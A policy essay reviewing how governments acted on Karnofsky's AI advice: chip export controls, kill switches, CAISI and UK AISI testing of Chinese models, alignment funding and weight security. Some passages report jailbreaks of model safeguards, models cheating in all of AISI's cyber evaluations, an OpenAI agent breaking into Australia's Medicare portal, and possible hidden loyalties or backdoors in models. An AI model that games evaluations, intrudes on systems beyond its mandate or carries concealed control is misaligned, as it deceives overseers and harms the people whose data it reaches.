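Yglesias was looking for a point at which a government could regulate AI developers worldwide. AI companies need large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines these manufacturers need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it had spent 17 years and $9 billion developing them. So governments could allow ASML to sell only to chipmakers that accepted certain rules, which would also apply to the AI companies that used their chips.

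Yglesias admitted that nobody he had spoken to had a convincing set of rules. One idea was to build a remote shut-off into the chips, or a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Either might give people more time in an emergency. Another idea was to limit how many chips a customer could link together, since training a large model takes many chips working in parallel. He thought the downsides were small: some lost business for ASML, a concession to the Netherlands on another matter, and perhaps slightly more expensive AI.

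The proposal fits Karnofsky's advice well, because a government could have the switches installed first and choose the rules later. However, keeping this option open would have meant acting early, because a switch has to be in a chip before the customer receives it, and every year of delay leaves more chips without one.

### Export controls

Nine days after the column, on 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Yglesias had noted that Washington was already pressing the Dutch to block ASML's exports to China, and that this policy had little to do with the global risk from AI. Governments went on to use the chokepoint he had described to restrict China. The Netherlands kept the most advanced machines out of China and in 2023 restricted exports of some older ones. But neither government made sales to other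 customers depend on AI safety, so the controls slowed only China.

The first rules included something like Karnofsky's limit on linking chips, covering powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made a version for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test and based the controls mainly on processing power. Karnofsky had asked for tighter controls that July, so the government did roughly what he wanted on this point.

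Trump later loosened the chip export controls. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, while Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits. Commercial interest explains the decision better than either of Karnofsky's frames, because a government that mainly feared Chinese AI, or AI itself, would hardly have let China buy these chips.

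Remote shut-off has fared worse. In the Action Plan, the White House asked officials to explore chips that can confirm their location, which would help catch smugglers. Days later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had hidden controls. The company publicly denied that they had any "kill switches" and argued against adding them. The dispute shows a problem that Yglesias did not discuss, which is that a switch will reassure the government holding it but alarm everyone else who depends on the chip. An international body might hold the switch instead, but no such body exists.

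### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Yglesias also imagined the more careful laboratories forming a club with a serious safety code, then pressing the others to join. Executives might refuse, citing antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Yglesias doubted that the law prohibited such a club, but he wanted the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to promise not to prosecute good-faith cooperation. The promise would help the more careful people inside companies win arguments with their colleagues.

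Amodei has since asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work doesn't have to wait for a waiver.

Even if federal agencies promised not to bring antitrust suits, as Yglesias wanted, customers could still sue the companies. Congress could protect the companies more fully by passing a law, but the law might also protect ordinary price-fixing or let the leading companies agree on rules that keep out newcomers.

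### Testing Chinese models

Karnofsky's top concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on other countries' AI, which could reveal a dangerous project or remove a reason to race. Much of the public evidence about foreign AI comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

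CAISI later began to express the gap in months, using a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then matches the Chinese model to an American model of about the same ability. The lag is the difference between their release dates. On CAISI's published scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

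By this method CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The choice of tests explains the difference. On three mathematics contests both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more, so those tests barely separated them. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to suspect that it chose them to favor American companies.

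Other estimates put Chinese models closer. The figures for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged most similar in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Approximate lag |
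|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber abilities | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |

A lag measured in months can still mean a large difference in what models can do. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test used flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network with nobody defending it, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts,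 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

These tests cover only models that a company has released. Karnofsky's advice also depended on knowing about projects in progress, including secret ones, which requires spies, intercepted messages or satellite pictures. The Action Plan told the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which is almost exactly what he suggested. Most of their findings are secret. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but that judgment doesn't show how close China was to doing so.

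### Did the findings calm the race?

Karnofsky had little historical reason to expect that reassuring intelligence would slow a race. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that the Germans had given up, but the project continued. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, far fewer than feared, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

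The American government responded similarly to the first DeepSeek evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in CAISI's press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump launched Genesis less than two months later. The administration also kept competing when Chinese models improved in 2026. DW reported new threats against China in July and accusations of intellectual property theft. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them.

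So officials treated both good and bad news as a reason to compete. This doesn't show that the evaluations made the race worse, because the White House had chosen its policy before CAISI published any of them, and companies would have pursued better models anyway. The evaluations sometimes helped to correct exaggeration. When Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited the joint British and American test in response, in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Without that test, Moonshot's account would have gone largely unchallenged.

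The findings were also less reassuring than Karnofsky had hoped. A government that learns its rival is ten years away has time to slow down, but a lead of four to eight months would barely be enough for one careful study of a new model's dangers. The United States could use even that time for caution only if its own companies slowed down together.

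## Government expertise, alignment funding and information security

The public tests of Chinese models came from two government institutes that did not exist when Karnofsky wrote his post. Britain and the United States each announced one before the end of 2023, which gave them some of the expertise he had recommended. Three years later, the British institute has more money than ever, but it can test American models early only if the US government tolerates it. The White House is increasing its control over the American institute.

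### Britain's institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. This research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tests leading models before companies release them. Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the sort of recruits Karnofsky had in mind, although it pays less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

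The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying alignment and loss of control, so its work on the risks that most worry Karnofsky changed less than the new name suggests. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

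By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading models. Some far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Testers could still get around every model's safeguards, but it took them about 40 times as long as it once had.

Some of the institute's research has little to do with approving products. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models and measured how much their opinions changed. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them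 a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues for the institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The result bears on an opinion Karnofsky gave in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that people are bad at changing a stranger's mind about something the stranger cares about. He worried more about AI companions, whose users might do extreme things out of loyalty to them. He may still be right about deeply held beliefs, since parting with some money is easier than giving up a conviction. But he based his view on how badly humans persuade strangers,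 and the study suggests that AI is better at persuasion than professional human persuaders.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may score well without having the skill the testers meant to measure.

### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year, far less than the British institute received. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. Like the British institute, it had no legal power to demand access to models.

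In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on cyberattacks and weapons and told it to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

By then the centre was a tiny division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still belonged to the Commerce Department, but the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national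 cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

Testers who work close to the president may find it easier to get a warning heard. However, Kratsios was one of the officials who signed the AI Action Plan, which aims for global dominance. If a test result suggested delaying an American model, it would go first to people committed to winning the race. If the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials ignored a warning. Some of its work still reaches the public through companies. In October the data company Scale AI released a test, made in partnership with the centre, of whether models could help people misuse chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

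The American experience shows that a new administration can reduce government expertise as easily as it can cancel a rule. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A statute would make the centre somewhat harder to change or abolish, a quality Karnofsky disliked in regulation.

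### Permission from Washington

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, which showed how much the institute depended on goodwill. The stated reason was to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

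The companies could share models again after 17 days, once the administration reversed itself. But a new model can spread widely in that time, and Britain had no legal way to shorten the wait.

Britain had followed Karnofsky's advice to build relationships with AI developers better than almost any other country, but the White House was an obstacle. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's defences. It also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make early access to models a condition of selling AI there, but a company might then have to choose between British law and a request from the White House.

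Close relationships can also make a government dependent on the companies it tests. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on computers by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

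Karnofsky had hoped that good relationships would help a crisis go smoothly, but in this case the first step, telling the victim, took about three months. If the agent had exposed or altered many records, officials would have lost that time for warning patients and closing the security hole. Some of the delay may have occurred because nobody had noticed the breach, which good relationships could not have helped with. But OpenAI was working with the American and British institutes throughout this period, and Australia still did not get the news promptly.

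A duty to report would be more reliable than a friendship if it covered the right incidents and sent reports to the right recipient. California's SB 53 meets neither condition in this case. It requires developers to notify California, and it defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach with minor effects would probably not count. The British committee listed mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Until then, Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

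### Public money for alignment

In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky suggested that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA fund alignment research. The NSF was already starting to do so. Around the time of his post, it invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with about $20 million for grants. Open Philanthropy, his own foundation, helped pay for it. The NSF awarded the first $10.9 million that autumn.

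Twenty million dollars is 0.2% of the two agencies' combined $10 billion a year. Spread over the programme's two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, it comes to about 0.1% a year. The full sum is 0.4% of the $5 billion that federal agencies had committed to the Genesis Mission by July 2026.

The US government also funded relevant work outside the programme, but the total is hard to calculate because agencies fund related work under many names. DARPA has funded research on defending models against inputs designed to fool them, and on mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. This work makes AI more dependable, but most of it does not address whether a very capable system might pursue aims of its own. In the Action Plan, the White House asked DARPA to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI, which is closer to what Karnofsky wanted.

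Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (roughly $20 million) from several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to about £27 million and was supporting about 60 projects in eight countries. The institute, which had a budget of £66 million, had raised more for alignment research than the NSF had put into its main programme on the subject. Some of the money came from companies that build the models this research aims to align.

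Karnofsky wanted the money to go to the most crucial problems, which is hard for an agency whose reviewers may disagree about what those are. This has become easier since 2023. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers could now deliberately train a deceptive model and then check whether a given method exposed the deception. A grant-maker can judge such a proposal by whether the method works, without first settling the larger arguments about AI.

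Karnofsky was less sure than before that alignment research had little downside. It might make people think the problem was closer to a solution than it was, or draw effort away from a better approach. It might also help a small group control its AI reliably enough to seize power. He thought anyone confident of improving the distant future was wrong, and gave alignment research as an example. These are reasons to choose projects carefully, but they hardly justify spending so little. Funding alignment research is the low-risk suggestion of his that the United States has followed least in proportion to its means.

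### Why stolen weights matter

Governments can require developers to test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training or being monitored, and can train it further until it no longer refuses. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that whatever a company did to make its model nice, the thief can "train that right out".

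Wiblin objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of theft to a billion dollars, which a state such as China could easily afford. He said better security might then give people false comfort, and that perhaps companies should not train such models at all, or should train them inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

Karnofsky replied that security is a matter of degree. A state attacking a harder target has to spend more time and take more risks, and may fail several times. Even a few months' delay could matter a great deal, since the developer might have a better model by the time the theft succeeded. The risk of getting caught also matters, especially if other countries punish theft. On the alternatives, he argued that refusing to train models would work only if everyone in the world refused for ever, and that if the NSA could protect a model,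 a company could probably learn to do so too.

Karnofsky said governments should "arguably" go well beyond the minimum standard he recommended and make companies treat every AI model as top-secret information, which would mean keeping it on computers cut off from outside networks. He admitted that this would be incredibly painful. Security specialists were also hard to hire. When Open Philanthropy was looking for one, Karnofsky asked one professional to look out for candidates, and the man laughed at him because everyone was asking the same thing. Karnofsky thought companies had to build good security years before they needed it.

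The research organisation RAND gave governments a scale for measuring it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
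| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million, 10 people and several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | $10 million, 100 people and a year |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion, 1,000 people and several years |

*Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that no developer could then reach level 5, the top of its scale, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. This supports Karnofsky's suggestion that governments help with security. It also fits his reply to Wiblin, whose example was a thief willing to spend a billion dollars. Stopping that thief would take level 5 security. A company at level 4 would still be vulnerable, but a state can afford only a few operations of that size and would have to give up other targets.

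### Karnofsky's second thoughts

By February 2026 Karnofsky doubted that protecting model weights was the best security priority, though he still thought it extremely important and accepted responsibility for having emphasised it. Working on Anthropic's security commitments had given him a better sense of how hard it was to stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic had put much effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large weight files harder to copy. He thought this was a pretty good bet, but worried that it had diverted attention from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks.

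He had explained another reason in July 2025. If ten companies have similar models and three of them become impossible to rob, a state can simply steal from one of the other seven. Suppose that a thief tries all ten, and that each has an independent 90% chance of holding out. The thief gets at least one model with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The figure falls only to about 61% if one company makes itself perfectly secure, but to about 10% if all ten raise their chance of holding out to 99%.

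Karnofsky therefore became more interested in integrity, meaning protection against sabotage. An attacker might give a model a secret loyalty or a hidden way to take control of it, and an AI that helps build its successors might do the same to them. Each company that prevents this gives the world one more model it can trust, even if other companies do not.

This is a good reason for a single company to change its priorities, since it gains little by protecting its weights if other companies don't protect theirs. But a government could reduce the risk greatly by making a rule that covers every company. Karnofsky's 2023 suggestion that governments enforce strong security therefore looks better given his later argument.

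Open-weight models somewhat weaken the case for protecting closed models from theft. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Since anyone can download these models for free, a thief who steals a better one gains only those months. But the developer and the government may still be finding out what the stolen model can do during that time.

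### What governments require and offer

No government has required security close to level 5. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk and for the physical equipment that holds them. Its code of practice calls for protection against insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers developers expect, so developers have considerable say in whether to prepare for hostile states. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

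Governments also offer developers some help with security. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, and in 2024 it and allied agencies published advice on running AI systems securely, including how to protect weights. In the Action Plan, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to work with developers to guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. Developers can decline this help, and those with the weakest security may be the least inclined to ask for it.
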